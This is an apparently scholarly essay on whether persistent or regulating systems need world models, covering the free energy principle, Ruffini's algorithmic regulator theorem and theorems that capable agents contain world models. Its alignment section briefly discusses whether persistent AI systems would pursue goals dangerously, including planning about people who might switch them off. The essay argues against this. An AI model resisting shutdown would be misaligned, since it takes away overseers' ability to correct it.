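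Even where the conditions hold, Aguilera and colleagues found that the free energy was of little use for predicting what the system would do next. The derivation assumes that the average rate of change in a given boundary state equals the rate at which the average changes. In their weakly coupled systems, the two are equal only if there is no noise and the agent senses its environment without affecting it. They compare the result to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which wouldn't let anyone predict what a particular animal will do.

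They also found that linear systems often have a synchronisation map whether or not they have a Markov blanket. The map requires only suitable correlations, so step 2 does little to support step 3.

*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the absence of circulation across the boundary was never a strict test of whether something counts as a system. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a related criticism, that some interesting systems have no blanket at all, by citing work on weaker, "soft" blankets. As the number of variables grows, the probability of finding a soft blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1. This makes the principle more widely applicable but less informative, because if nearly any collection of variables has a blanket, having one does little to distinguish a mouse from an arbitrary region of the field it lives in.

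### Paths and moving boundaries

A better answer to the first counterexample is to consider whole histories instead of single moments. Someone who has read every back issue of the newspaper can account for every opinion the two neighbours got from it. Similarly, if the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary, and their random fluctuations are independent, then their histories are independent given the boundary's full history and the starting states. The causal boundary is therefore enough, with no special condition on circulation.

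*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the principle on this basis, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents a similar version. Neither version assumes a steady state, so both suit animals better, since animals grow, age and die. The beliefs are now about the outside's whole path, and they still depend on the most likely internal path for a given boundary path. Friston and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large thing follows its most likely path because its random fluctuations average out. That may be true of a stone, but it's harder to believe of *E. coli*, which loses most of the available information about its surroundings to noise inside the cell.

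Boundaries can also move. A flame constantly replaces its material, and an organism does the same more slowly, so critics have offered both as counterexamples. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of these criticisms come from an earlier focus on blankets made of a fixed set of variables, and it lets the blanket change over time.

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that none of this settles whether the boundary belongs to the world or to the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. For example, someone who wants to know whether a path is slippery, and already knows that it's wet, may be able to ignore whether it rained. In that network "wet" is a blanket, but it isn't a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues argue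 that the free energy literature slides from this use, in which a scientist makes inferences *with* a model, to one in which a real boundary encloses something that makes inferences itself, even though the mathematics of the first use doesn't establish the second.

Friston and colleagues define a thing as something whose inside and outside are independent. This is consistent, but it makes the boundary an assumption of the argument, not a result, and whoever describes the system still chooses the variables. Friston and colleagues also show that the most likely internal paths match those of a Bayesian filter, and they say this is more than an "as if" description. The match establishes that the system and the filter follow the same equations, but a critic could accept that without agreeing that the system makes inferences.

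### The dark room

Real animals go out and explore, but if whatever persists avoids surprise, an animal should instead find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to it.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this objection in 2012 by arguing that surprise depends on what is normal for the creature, and that a dark room is a strange place for most creatures to spend their lives. They compare it to arriving for a football match and being surprised to find the ground empty and nothing happening.

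Suppose a mouse spends 70 per cent of its time foraging, 29 per cent in its nest and 1 per cent shut in bare, dark places. The surprise of these states is 0.5, 1.8 and 6.6 bits respectively. A mouse in a dark room can predict the next minute almost perfectly, but it is still in a very improbable state for a mouse. The objection is mistaken because it equates the probability of what the mouse will sense next, given that it is in the room, with the probability of its being there at all.

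Another answer concerns actions whose results are still uncertain. Friston and colleagues derive a quantity called *expected free energy*, which equals the expected surprise of the sensations that a course of action leads to, minus the information it is expected to provide. Staying in the dark provides no information. If two routes have the same expected surprise, but one lets the mouse see on the way which of two equally likely holes contains food, that route's expected free energy is 1 bit lower, and so better.

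The 2012 answer removes the paradox only by taking the mouse's normal life as given. The principle doesn't explain the 70 per cent figure, which presumably comes from natural selection. A blind cave fish has different odds, so it is right to stay in the dark. Low surprise, like low entropy, is not in itself a sign of life. It is relevant to survival only once someone has specified the states in which the animal can live.

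### Stones and strange particles

Every step of the argument applies to the stone in the field, so on this account the stone has a model of the air. Friston and colleagues make the general claim, attributing a cycle of perception and action to "anything that exists, in virtue of possessing a Markov blanket". The simple form of the theory requires at least as many internal states as sensory ones, which excludes some small things. A real stone meets this condition because it has far more atoms inside than on its surface.

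The stone's core warms and cools with the air, so the stone's model isn't trivial in the way a doorstop's is. But this information about the air's temperature makes no difference to the stone's survival, so it isn't semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense.

Friston and colleagues also point out that the same account applies after swapping the labels "inside" and "outside". The air would then count as having beliefs about the core of the stone.

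Defenders separate stones from animals by adding conditions. In the version based on paths, Friston and colleagues classify things, which they call particles, in three ways:

- An *active* particle has active states, through which its inside affects the world, and an *inert* one doesn't.
- A *conservative* particle is large enough for its random fluctuations to be negligible, and a *dissipative* one isn't.
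- In a *strange* particle, the active states affect the inside only by way of the senses. In an *ordinary* one, they affect it directly.

A strange particle has to infer its own actions, just as someone with a numb hand has to look to see what the hand is doing. Its beliefs therefore cover its actions as well as the outside world. Friston and colleagues show that such a particle looks as if it chooses actions with low expected free energy, seeking information and the sensations typical of its kind. They suggest that strange particles may be the right way to describe sentient behaviour.

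This comes much closer to a world model, because the beliefs now cover what would follow from different actions. But a room thermostat seems to be strange too, at least if one ignores noise, because its heater affects the switch only by warming the air that reaches the sensor. The thermostat plans nothing, so being strange depends on how a thing is connected and doesn't show that it compares possible futures. Ordinary particles also persist without being strange, so persistence alone implies no more than the kind of model the stone has.

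### Learning a model from an arcade game

Engineers use the same mathematics to build agents, an approach called active inference. They write down a model of how hidden causes produce observations, assign high probability to the observations they want, and let the program act to bring them about. Biehl and colleagues say their criticisms don't affect this work, because it assumes from the start that the agent minimises free energy.

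Usually the engineer has to supply the model. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) describe a program that learns the model from observations alone. They test it on a small arcade game with a screen of 12 by 9 pixels, in which a paddle hits a ball at rows of targets. Only the central targets earn a reward. The player incurs a loss if it misses the ball, or if a bomb lands on the paddle when the ball isn't there to protect it.

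The program learns in three phases:

1. It watches 10,000 frames in which the paddle moves at random. The game has 111 channels of observation, and the program sorts them into 19 groups according to their mutual information. Within each group, every distinct combination of observations becomes one hidden state. This compression is essentially lossless.
2. It watches more random play and learns only from stretches that include a reward. It deletes every transition into a punished state, and every state that has no path to or from a reward within 32 steps. Eventually the remaining paths join up, so that each reward leads on to another.
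3. It plays the game itself, always heading for the nearest reward by the shortest route it knows, and keeps learning from the results.

The second phase is heavily lossy. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 possible transitions between them, but about 1,000 transitions, or 0.4 per cent, are enough for expert play. Friston and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off.

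The result fully counts as a compressed world model because it predicts how the screen will change in response to the paddle. It also has a kind of persistence, since the program keeps only what it needs to go from reward to reward indefinitely. A model this selective presumably does badly when something pushes the player off the known paths, and the third phase is meant to fix that.

However, the researchers chose which outcomes count as rewards and punishments and gave the program a rule for discarding everything else, so the compression doesn't follow from the fact that the program persists. Friston and colleagues themselves call the general principle a "somewhat tautological description", which becomes useful once someone specifies the states that the agent should prefer.

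## The algorithmic regulator: regulation as compression

Giulio Ruffini, who models brains at the company Neuroelectrics in Barcelona, starts from how much simpler a system's output becomes when a regulator is at work. An observer can estimate this, and Ruffini uses it instead of specifying the states an agent should prefer. If the output becomes much simpler, he infers that the regulator contains a model of the world it acts on. *Pattern, Persist* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026) calls regulation "model-building in disguise" and equates persisting with predicting, extending the argument to everything that robustly persists.

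### Three engines and a goal

Ruffini's work belongs to a programme he calls the Kolmogorov theory, which tries to explain life, mind and experience through compression. Its central idea is the *algorithmic agent*. Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025), in *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, define it as an information-processing system that interacts with the world in both directions, infers and runs compressive models, plans, and acts to maximise an objective function. It has three main parts:

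- The *modelling engine* builds short programs that reproduce the data the agent receives.
- The *objective function* gives each state a number for how good it is.
- The *planning engine* tries out actions on the model and picks the ones that score well.

This is roughly Craik's small-scale model with a score added. The three parts needn't be physically separate. In *The Agentic Compressor*, Ruffini (2026) says that a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms and can switch off a heater, performs the functions of all three. He adds that a thermostat or a bacterium updates its model by a fixed rule, whereas a scientist also chooses how to revise hers. He regards a large language model as a ready-made modelling engine that gets its objective and planning instructions from the prompt.

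*The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* (Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues, 2024) uses the three parts to sort the causes of depression, which it defines as a persistently low output from the objective function. The output may be low because the model is too pessimistic, because the objective function is faulty and nothing feels good, or because the planning fails. It can also be low when all three parts work properly and the person's circumstances really are bad.

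The goal of natural agents is *telehomeostasis*, the persistence of self or kind. Ruffini and colleagues distinguish it from homeostasis, which suggests stability by reacting to change, and from allostasis, which is stability by predicting change. Telehomeostasis also includes copying. A Pacific salmon that dies a few days after spawning has failed at homeostasis, but its kind persists.

The 2025 paper presents the modelling engine as a consequence of Conant and Ashby's theorem, which it quotes by title. Their proof doesn't establish the claim in its title, so the theory needed a better argument. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini acknowledges this criticism and offers his own theorem.

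### With the regulator on and off

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs. They exchange signals for N steps, and the world prints a string of N bits, the readout. A second run uses the same world with a null regulator, which sends nothing but zeros. If x is the readout with the regulator on and y the readout with it off, the complexity gap is

Δ = K(y) − K(x)

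Ruffini calls R a good algorithmic regulator if Δ is above zero, meaning that the regulator makes the readout easier to describe.

Suppose someone reads the temperature of a room once a day for 1,000 days. The readings have a standard deviation of 4 degrees without heating and 1 degree with a thermostat. If the readings follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another, reducing the spread to a quarter shortens the description of each reading by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the gap over all 1,000 readings is about 2,000 bits.

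The average hardly affects this figure, because stating the average once takes only a few bits. A thermostat that held the room at 350°F with the same small scatter would have the same gap. Ruffini lists rewarding trivially predictable outcomes as a weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem, but his own measure has the same weakness. He suggests using a record of errors as the readout, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a room that is always exactly 150 degrees too hot has a very compressible record of errors.

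No algorithm can compute K, so Ruffini proposes running the same compression program on both readouts and comparing the compressed lengths over repeated trials. He also recommends control runs with a regulator that acts at random. The estimate can still be far off, because it is the difference between two upper bounds on K. For example, an ordinary compression program wouldn't find the short program for the digits of π, so if a regulator silenced a world that prints them, the estimated gap would be far larger than the true one.

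### The bound on one pair

Ruffini's main theorem concerns someone who has seen the simple readout x and wants to know which world and regulator produced it. For any pair (W,R) that prints x, the probability of that pair is limited by the gap and by M(W:R), the information the two programs share:

P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ)

Here C is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof has five steps.

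1. Treat the world and the regulator as one program. Before anyone sees the output, a program of length L has a probability of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. Seeing x rules out every program that prints something else. All the programs that print x have a combined prior probability of about 2^(−K(x)), by a standard result called the coding theorem. The probability of the pair, given x, is therefore about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
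2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M.
3. The world program prints y when the regulator is off. Apart from a constant, K(W) must therefore be at least K(y), because otherwise W would provide a shorter description of y than the shortest one.
4. Putting these together, the exponent in step 1 is at most M − Δ − K(R), plus a constant.
5. K(R) is never negative, so dropping it leaves a simpler limit that is still true.

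If Δ is 100 bits, a world-regulator pair that shares 40 bits of information has a probability of at most C · 2^(−60), and each further shared bit doubles this limit. Ruffini concludes that a large gap counts against explanations in which the regulator contains little information about the world.

He calls the result distribution-free because it makes no assumption about the statistics of the world's output. But it does assume the prior in step 1, and neither engineering nor natural selection produces regulators by drawing programs at random.

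### A thermostat that never gets it exactly right

This approach has the advantage of covering regulators that are far from perfect. An ordinary thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, so the temperature keeps rising and falling and the error never settles at zero. The thermostat also has no integrator, so it fails the internal model principle's requirement for exact regulation.

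Ruffini still counts the thermostat as a good regulator, because a regular rise and fall in temperature takes few bits to describe. He credits it with a "very compressed model" of the house and its surroundings. In this model, heating warms the room, the room responds slowly, and the weather and the chosen temperature don't change much from hour to hour. Someone who knows the thermostat's rule could therefore describe the house in slightly fewer bits, and M is above zero.

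That may be right, but the amount of information is so small that it might not count under the definition. Ruffini ignores differences up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the programs' lengths. For a world program of 10,000 bits, that term is about 13 bits times an unspecified constant. Two switching temperatures may well contain less information than that about a house.

M also does not indicate whether the thermostat works. Reversing its switch would leave M almost the same. Similarly, LuValle and colleagues built an inverting controller that carried as much information as the one that worked.

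### The mute button

The theorem limits the probability of a single pair, but Ruffini draws a conclusion about all pairs together. He states that the probability that M falls short of Δ by k bits or more is at most about 2^(−k), and that M is therefore almost certain to lie close to Δ. If that were true, anyone who measured a gap of 10,000 bits could be nearly sure that the regulator held about 10,000 bits of information about its world.

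This step doesn't seem to follow. M can't exceed K(R), apart from a small constant, because knowing the regulator can't save more bits than the regulator contains. If the thermostat's program is 100 bits long, it shares at most 100 bits with the world, yet the gap over 1,000 days was 2,000 bits. Ruffini's claim would still hold if such cases were a negligible share of the possible explanations, but a simple artificial world shows that they aren't.

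Suppose a world prints 10,000 zeros if the first bit it receives from the regulator is a 1, and otherwise prints 10,000 random bits stored in its program. A regulator that sends a 1 and does nothing else needs a program of perhaps 20 bits. The gap is about 10,000 bits, but the regulator shares at most 20 bits with the world. The same regulator would work in any world of this kind, because it needs no information about the random bits.

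M therefore falls short of Δ by at least 9,980 bits. According to Ruffini's claim, all explanations of this sort together should have a probability of no more than about 2^(−9,980), but their total probability can be much higher. Each one is extremely improbable, because its world has to contain one particular string of 10,000 random bits. But there are about 2^10,000 such strings, and each gives a different world with a mute button. When the probabilities are added up, the number of strings cancels the improbability of each string, so the total depends on the length of the rest of the program, which contains the instructions for the button and the regulator. If these instructions take 50 bits, the total is around 2^(−50), and it would be the same if the noise were a million bits long.

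Even 2^(−50) is too low an estimate of the mute buttons' probability. Most competing explanations for a row of zeros are worlds that print zeros anyway, and the run with the regulator off rules those out. Every remaining world must contain about 10,000 bits of complexity, so the mute buttons' share of the remaining probability is much larger. Dismissing them because their initial probability is low is like arguing that nobody will win a lottery because each ticket is unlikely to win.

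A regulator that does share information with its world makes a useful comparison. Suppose the world has no mute button and instead combines its noise with the regulator's signal, printing 0 wherever the two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. With the null regulator, the noise comes through unchanged. To silence it, the regulator must send the same 10,000 random bits, as noise-cancelling headphones do with sound. In round figures, leaving out the fixed parts of the programs:

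| | Mute button | Noise canceller |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity gap, Δ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of the regulator, K(R) | 20 | 10,000 |
| Shared information, M | at most 20 | 10,000 |
| Length of both together, K(W,R) | 10,000 to 10,020 | 10,000 |
| Ruffini's limit on one pair | at most C · 2^(−9,980) | C |
| The same limit with K(R) left in | at most C · 2^(−10,000) | C · 2^(−10,000) |

In the fifth row, the noise canceller looks vastly more plausible than the mute button only because step 5 of the proof dropped K(R). With K(R) left in, the exponent is M − K(R) − Δ. Since M can't exceed K(R), the limit is about C · 2^(−Δ) or lower for every pair, however much the two programs share. Shared information only makes up for the extra length of a more elaborate regulator. The two kinds of explanation are about equally probable, and a gap of 10,000 bits gives hardly any reason to prefer one to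 the other.

The published version doesn't resolve this. It mentions the sharper limit with K(R), but says it drops the term to focus on the two quantities that are easy to interpret. It repeats the claim that M lies close to Δ. It also says that the combined program is typically not much longer than K(x). This can't be true when the gap is large, because the combined program is at least as long as the world program, whose length is at least about K(y) by step 3.

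In an appendix to the preprint, Ruffini discusses chance successes, using a world that prints only zeros if the regulator's opening signals are zeros, and random bits otherwise. A regulator that shares almost no information with this world can make it print only zeros. But the null regulator also sends zeros and gets the same result, so the gap disappears. The gap remains in the mute button example because the null regulator doesn't press the button.

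The appendix also gives a weaker version of the claim, which holds if one can work out the regulator from the world and its output. Under that condition, if the output is very simple, M must be nearly as large as K(R). The noise canceller meets the condition because a different signal would have produced a different output, but the mute button doesn't, because every regulator that presses it gets the same row of zeros. Ashby's law of requisite variety has a similar exception for disturbances that lead to the same outcome under one response. In both cases, the regulator needs little information about the world if a single action works against every disturbance, such as closing a window against street noise.

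The theorem therefore leaves two modest results. First, any particular explanation becomes less probable as the gap grows. Second, if two particular pairs have equally long worlds and equally long regulators, the pair whose world and regulator share more information is more probable. Neither result lets an observer infer the size of a regulator's model from the gap.

### Goals and plans, as if

Ruffini also argues that a good algorithmic regulator acts as if it had an objective and a planner. The universal probability of a string is the combined prior probability of all the programs that print it. By the coding theorem, the readout with the regulator on has about 2^Δ times the universal probability of the readout with it off. Ruffini concludes that on this run the regulator behaves as if it were maximising Δ, or equivalently making the readout as simple as possible.

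Establishing the planner takes even less argument. A deterministic regulator always does the same thing after the same history, so an observer can write down its policy as a table of histories and actions. Ruffini calls the existence of this policy "tautological" and says that a regulator needn't compute K or contain a separate planning part.

The factor of 2^Δ applies to any two strings that differ by Δ in complexity, whatever produced them. It compares what happened with what would have happened under the null regulator, and leaves out the regulator's other options. If a better thermostat would have achieved a gap of 3,000 bits, it is odd to describe one that achieved 2,000 as maximising the gap. An observer would have to see many choices to infer a preference. Ruffini cites results from economics showing that someone whose choices are consistent enough can be described as maximising some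 utility function, but a single run can't show that kind of consistency.

Ruffini's objective and planner are thus an observer's interpretations, like the beliefs in the theorem by Virgo and colleagues. Virgo's observer at least has to choose a goal and check that the system meets it. In Ruffini's theory, every regulator has the same as-if objective, to keep the readout simple, and the observer chooses what to record.

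### From persisting patterns to agents

*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) uses the theorem to connect persistence with agency. The argument goes as follows.

1. A pattern persists if its compressed identity, the short description that makes it the same pattern, survives over time.
2. In a world that keeps disturbing the pattern, something has to absorb, cancel or export the disturbances before they accumulate. That is a regulator, and it may be anywhere in the pattern or its surroundings.
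3. By Ruffini's theorem, the regulator shares information with the world, and an observer can treat it as having an objective and a planner.
4. The pattern is an agent only if the regulator is inside it.
5. The agent is telehomeostatic only if the regulator's objective is the persistence of the pattern itself.

A painting in a museum may last for centuries because an air-conditioning system keeps the room dry, but the painting isn't an agent because that regulator is outside it. If we draw the boundary around a house with a thermostat, the regulator is inside, so the house passes step 4, as a living cell does. The cell also passes step 5, but the house fails it because the thermostat's objective is a comfortable temperature rather than the house's survival.

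The preprint also argues that regulation takes energy. In a closed and reversible world, anyone who knows the laws and the elapsed time can compute the present state from a past one, or the reverse. The shortest description of the whole world therefore stays about the same length. If a regulator makes one part simpler, the complexity it removes must move elsewhere.

If a room could end the night at any of eight equally likely temperatures, a heating system that brings it to the same temperature in every case removes 3 bits of information from the room. By Landauer's principle, this takes at least 3kT ln 2 of energy, or about 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A one-kilowatt heater uses about 10²³ times as much every second, so the minimum is negligible in practice. It matters in theory because it applies whenever a regulator turns many possible states into one. An isolated atom persists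 without doing this, so its minimum is zero.

### Hurricanes, cells and brains

Ruffini and Castaldo describe agency as a matter of degree. They hold that a hurricane, a cell and even a thermostat each carry a model of their world. These models differ in complexity, which they propose to measure by how much of the world and of the system's own past the model compresses, how many different models the system could acquire through experience, and how long changes to the model last.

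A hurricane's model has few dimensions and soon disappears, while a cell's has many, retains what has happened and can keep changing. Ruffini and Castaldo cite experiments in which slime moulds, which have no nervous system, learned to ignore harmless stimuli. In another experiment, human non-nerve cells showed the spacing effect, where repetitions spread over time leave a stronger trace than the same amount all at once. A brain would presumably rank higher than a cell on all three measures, though the essay gives no figures for them.

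Without figures, it is hard to say how the measures would combine. The measures also don't settle whether the model belongs to the cell or to its lineage. *E. coli* remembers recent concentrations for about ten seconds, while its genes have linked warmth with low oxygen for countless generations. If only the short-term memory counts, the bacterium seems to be an agent only to a very slight degree, but if the genetic link counts too, the agent may be the lineage rather than the cell.

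A scale based on models also measures little about the other two engines. A computer that forecasts the weather has a far more detailed model of the atmosphere than any bird, but it doesn't use the model to keep anything within bounds. It would hardly count as an algorithmic agent under the full definition, because it has no objective of its own and doesn't act. Model quality can therefore rank systems only after some other criterion has established that they are agents.

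The hurricane is a doubtful case even at the bottom of the scale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use it as an example of something with almost no semantic information. Ruffini and Castaldo say that it must have a model to regulate, but they don't identify its regulator or measure what that regulator shares with the ocean.

### Does persistence lead to agency?

Some things persist without regulating anything. In the lecture slides *The Algorithmic Weltanschauung*, Ruffini (2025) divides persistent patterns into those that seem "rather impervious to the world", such as protons and diamonds, and those that interact with it and build models. Only the second kind counts as agents. This division is sensible, but it means that "to persist is to predict" applies to only one way of persisting. Dittrich and Kinne similarly limited their argument to active persisters.

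For patterns that do need a regulator, step 3 of the argument relies on the theorem, which guarantees little, as the mute button shows. A tortoise that withdraws into its shell whenever anything touches it has one response that works against many kinds of attacker, so it doesn't need a model that tells them apart. Its regulator is inside the pattern and helps the pattern persist, so the tortoise satisfies steps 4 and 5, even though its model may be very small.

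Step 5 has a different problem, which is that the only objective the theorem attributes to a regulator is a simple readout. This objective matches the pattern's own persistence only if someone chooses a readout that stays simple while the pattern survives and becomes complicated when it fails. Death can instead make a readout simpler. For example, a dead animal in cold storage has a simpler readout than a living one.

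Stress may have a similar effect on living animals. Budaev, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction fails*, suggest that when an animal can no longer predict or control its surroundings, it relies less on its feedback controllers and its behaviour becomes simpler. They cite zebrafish that, after exposure to a chemical alarm signal, kept making the same responses in a Y-shaped maze whatever the outcome. If the readout were the fish's movements, a loss of control would look like good regulation. Ruffini could reply that the readout should be a variable the fish needs to keep steady, such as its blood oxygen. That is reasonable, but a biologist would already have to know what the fish needs to survive.

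Ruffini and Castaldo, like Ashby, explain the objective by natural selection, since the lineages that remain are "tautologically" those whose objectives kept them alive. But this doesn't show that the objective requires a rich model, because selection also preserves lineages that survive through shells, spores or very large numbers of offspring.

### What it implies for AI alignment

Both versions of *Pattern, Persist* apply the theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about giving a powerful machine the wrong objective. Ruffini and Castaldo reply that evolution never specified a correct objective for anything. A predator and its prey have different goals, and it is enough that the two together are stable. On this view, designers should choose the local objectives of many agents, and the limits on them, so that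 the whole system of people and machines persists.

A whole can persist while some of its parts do badly. The relation between predator and prey can be stable for thousands of years, but it is stable because the predator keeps eating the prey. People who want AI systems to treat them well therefore need a separate condition on how the parts fare.

The theory also doesn't show that persistent AI systems would become dangerous. *Instrumental convergence without agency* treats persistence as the task of repairing a degraded system, and argues that strategic and dangerous pursuit of goals may not follow from persistent organisation. For example, a program can restore a damaged database from backups for years without making plans about the people who might switch it off.

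## Agents with many goals and the world model in their behaviour

Watching a program that only restores a database from backups reveals little about whether it models its environment. An agent that takes instructions is easier to examine, because someone can set it different goals and compare its choices. Richens and colleagues proved that if such an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works, to within a known error. By their definition, the agent then has a world model. They present the result as an answer to Brooks, whose can-collecting robot worked without a world model but had only one task.

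### Goals, depth and failure

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually, turn on the dishwasher at the next step, and eventually return to its charger. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

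The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

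√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Betting on a door

The proof makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it, then swings shut. The robot has a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can flash a light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.

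The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its success depends on which alternative it chooses. Its first action shows which one it chose.

| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | beep |

As k rises, the best robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3 for the probability. Someone who knew only where the robot switched could work out that the true value lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow the range.

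A failure rate above zero makes the switching point less precise. If the robot beeps at k = 2, it succeeds 38 per cent of the time instead of 62, or about three fifths as often. A failure rate of 0.1 rules this out, but 0.4 would allow it, so a robot with the higher rate might switch at 2 instead of 3.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal of depth 51 has 25 pushes. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.0105 at depth 5,001, so reducing this limit to a tenth takes goals about a hundred times as long. The error is smaller for agents that are close to optimal, because for small δ and large n it shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

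The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a transition happens 1 per cent of the time, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that has a limited horizon or sometimes fails needn't learn every unlikely transition. This matters for survival because many events that kill animals are rare on any given day.

### Agents that failed some of their goals

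Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent first took random actions for between 500 and 10,000 steps. The researchers trained ten agents at each training length and queried them with goals of different depths.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's standard, but the method still worked. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 per cent. For any given agent, however, longer goals soon stopped reducing the error. The most experienced agents' error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and was still 0.031 at depth 600. By then, the main source of error was presumably the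 agents' limited knowledge.

These agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from their experience. The method used only the choices that model led to, without access to the model itself. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains why complete failure on some goals needn't matter. Its version of the theorem assumes a limit only on the *average* failure rate over a set of bets like the one on the door, and it allows the agent to choose at random. The average error is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√n, a term proportional to the average failure rate, and a small remainder. With one choice of constants, an average failure rate of 10 per cent adds 0.15 to the limit on the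 error, and longer goals don't remove it.

### Goals for the next step only

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent chooses perfectly when it has to reach some set of states at the very next step, its choices place no limit on any transition probability, so the lack of a useful limit isn't a defect of the method.

If all the actions have the same effects, whatever the agent does is optimal, whether the probability of a given transition is 0, 1 or anything in between. So nobody can rule out any value of that probability by watching the agent choose.

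The choices still carry some information. If a robot wants the door open at the next step and pushes it instead of pulling, pushing must work at least as often as pulling. But the robot would push whether the chances of success were 90 per cent for pushing and 80 for pulling, or 30 and 20. It only needs to rank its actions, while the bets over many pushes require the actual probabilities.

Braitenberg's vehicles and an ordinary thermostat respond to their current sensor readings, so this exception probably covers much of what they do. Nayebi makes the same connection to Conant and Ashby's theorem. A constant response may be enough for immediate control, but it fails when a goal requires several coordinated steps.

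### Coin tosses and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent can choose at random, an observer can learn about the door from its choices only if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin between beeping and flashing would win half its bets, so its success rate would never be less than half the best possible, but its choices would depend only on the coin. When the failure rate is below one half, the observer can find the value of k at which the agent starts to beep more often than it flashes. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the limit on it is higher. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.19 with 25 tries and 0.013 with 2,500.

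The same limit holds when the agent sees only unreliable or incomplete signs of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive. The limit holds because the goals are still about the true states and have no deadline. An agent that can't see where it is can wander at random and will eventually push the door ten times. It only has to get the opening bet right, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell.

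A blind agent could hardly have learned how often the door opens, so its knowledge would have to come from a designer or from selection. The theorem shows what a capable agent's policy must contain but doesn't explain how it could get there. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true states, because an agent to which everything looks the same can then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

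Nayebi treats hidden states differently, by asking what an agent must remember. In his version, the agent bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. If two histories call for clearly different bets, the memory of an agent with a low average failure rate must distinguish them. Similarly, the skipper's note in Wentworth's example had to distinguish two skies once the owner could ask for a long trip. The argument covers only distinctions that the bets test.

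Cifuentes also made the goals simpler. The bet on ten pushes accepts any order of results, so the full goal lists 1,024 sequences, and with 25 pushes it would list more than 33 million. Each of his goals lists only two sequences, for example "push once and the door opens" and "push s times and the door stays shut every time".

The robot's door has a 30 per cent chance of opening on each try. The chance of three failures in a row is 34 per cent, and of four, 24 per cent. The best robot therefore bets on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. These two choices alone show that the door's chance of opening is between about 28 and 32 per cent. In general, the error in such estimates shrinks as log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. Richens and colleagues had already used bets of this kind in their experiment, but with a weaker guarantee.

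### When the environment changes

All these results keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in which the environment changes. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the theorem shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to series of decisions.

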